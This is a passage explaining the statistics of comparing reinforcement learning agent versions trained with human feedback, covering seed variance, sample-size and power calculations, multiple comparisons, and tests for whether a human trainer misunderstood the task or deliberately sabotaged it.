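Two groups of runs can look different by chance alone. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports ten training runs of one algorithm on a simulated running task that differed only in the random seed, the number that starts the random number generator. Splitting the runs into two groups of five produced an apparently significant difference (p = 0.0016). *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) gives a similar example on the same task, with p = 0.031 for two sets of five runs whose true performance was the same.

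To estimate how many runs each version needs, let σ be the standard deviation between runs and d the smallest difference worth detecting. A standard approximation is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d²

The 1.96 allows a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d. With σ = 20 and d = 10,

n = 2 × 7.85 × 400 / 100 ≈ 63

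Detecting a difference of 5 points instead of 10 takes four times as many runs, about 252 per version. Detecting a drop of 27 points, like the robot's, takes only about ten per version. With five runs per version, the designer would have only about a 10% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points, and the difference would have to be around 40 points for an 80% chance.

Some human trainers help the agent a lot and others harm it, so results often vary more with human trainers than without them. If the standard deviation were 30 with trainers and 20 without, the comparison would need about 103 runs in each group. Colas and colleagues recommend Welch's t-test, which doesn't assume that both groups vary equally.

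A full diagnosis involves several comparisons, and each adds a chance of a false alarm. If the designer compares four versions with the agent alone, the chance of at least one false alarm can approach 20%. Colas and colleagues suggest dividing the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With four comparisons, the threshold falls to 1.25% and the number of runs rises from 63 to about 90.

Running 90 sessions with people is a lot of work. A designer can instead replay one session in 90 runs, but the results will then depend on whatever was unusual about that session. If one person does all 90 sessions, the designer will learn a lot about that person but little about trainers in general. It may be better to use scripted trainers for the first comparisons and bring in people once only one or two explanations are left.

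Each finished agent also needs enough test questions or attempts. Verma describes a comparison in which the ranking from 36 samples changed with 500. If an agent's true success rate is 60%, the standard error of its measured rate is about 8 percentage points with 36 attempts and about 2 with 500.

A trainer may have harmed the agent even when a test finds no significant difference. If the 95% interval for the trainer's effect runs from −12 to +4 points, the trainer may have lowered the agent's score by 12 points. A designer who wants to rule out serious harm should decide in advance how large a loss would matter, then either plan the number of runs around that loss or keep adding runs until the interval is narrow enough.

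### Testing the trainer's intent

Once these checks point to the feedback itself, the designer can investigate the trainer's intent. A single trainer's ordinary feedback is equally consistent with opposite goals, so tests of intent need outside information, such as answers the designer already knows.

Questions with known answers should look like ordinary questions, and some should be easy for anyone who understands the task. A trainer who gets the easy ones wrong may have misunderstood the instructions. The designer can explain the instructions again, ask the trainer to repeat them back and then measure the error rate on new questions. Detecting a fall in the error rate from 30% to 10%, at the 5% significance level with 80% power, takes about 60 questions before the explanation and 60 after.

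A large improvement suggests an honest misunderstanding, though an adversary who realised that someone was checking might also improve. If the errors continue even though the trainer can explain the rule correctly, a misunderstanding is less likely. The trainer may still be unable to see the mistakes.

Paying trainers for correct answers helps to identify carelessness, because a careless trainer can improve by trying harder. It is less useful for identifying hostility. Wen and colleagues' evaluators earned more for correct judgments but still accepted a lot of wrong work, so errors that persist despite a bonus don't establish hostility. An adversary may also care more about doing damage than about the bonus, or may take the bonus and lie only where checks seem unlikely.

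The pattern of errors can reveal more than the overall error rate. Errors concentrated in critical cases may suggest sabotage, but honest trainers can also produce this pattern because critical cases are often harder. Suppose a trainer is wrong 10% of the time overall, but makes 10 errors in the 20 cases where a mistake would do the most damage. If every case carried the same 10% risk of error, the chance of 10 or more errors in those 20 cases would be about 7 in a million. If an honest trainer had a 50% risk of error in each of them, the chance would be 59%.

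A less extreme pattern is weak evidence even when the cases are equally difficult. About 1.1% of honest trainers with a 10% error rate would make six or more errors in 20 cases, so a company that screened 1,000 such trainers would wrongly suspect about 11.

To separate the effects of difficulty and stakes, the designer can take 40 similar questions and pick 20 at random to describe as critical. The trainer's knowledge should be about the same for both groups. The trainer might then make 10 errors in the "critical" group and 2 in the other. If the description made no difference, the chance of a split at least this lopsided toward the "critical" group would be about 0.7%.

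A result like this would show that the trainer responds to the stakes, which is closer to evidence of intent than a high error rate is. It wouldn't prove sabotage, because some honest people make more mistakes under pressure. The designer could repeat the test with trainers known to be reliable and see whether the description affects them the same way. An adversary who lied equally often in both groups would pass the test, but many of their lies would be about answers that hardly matter.
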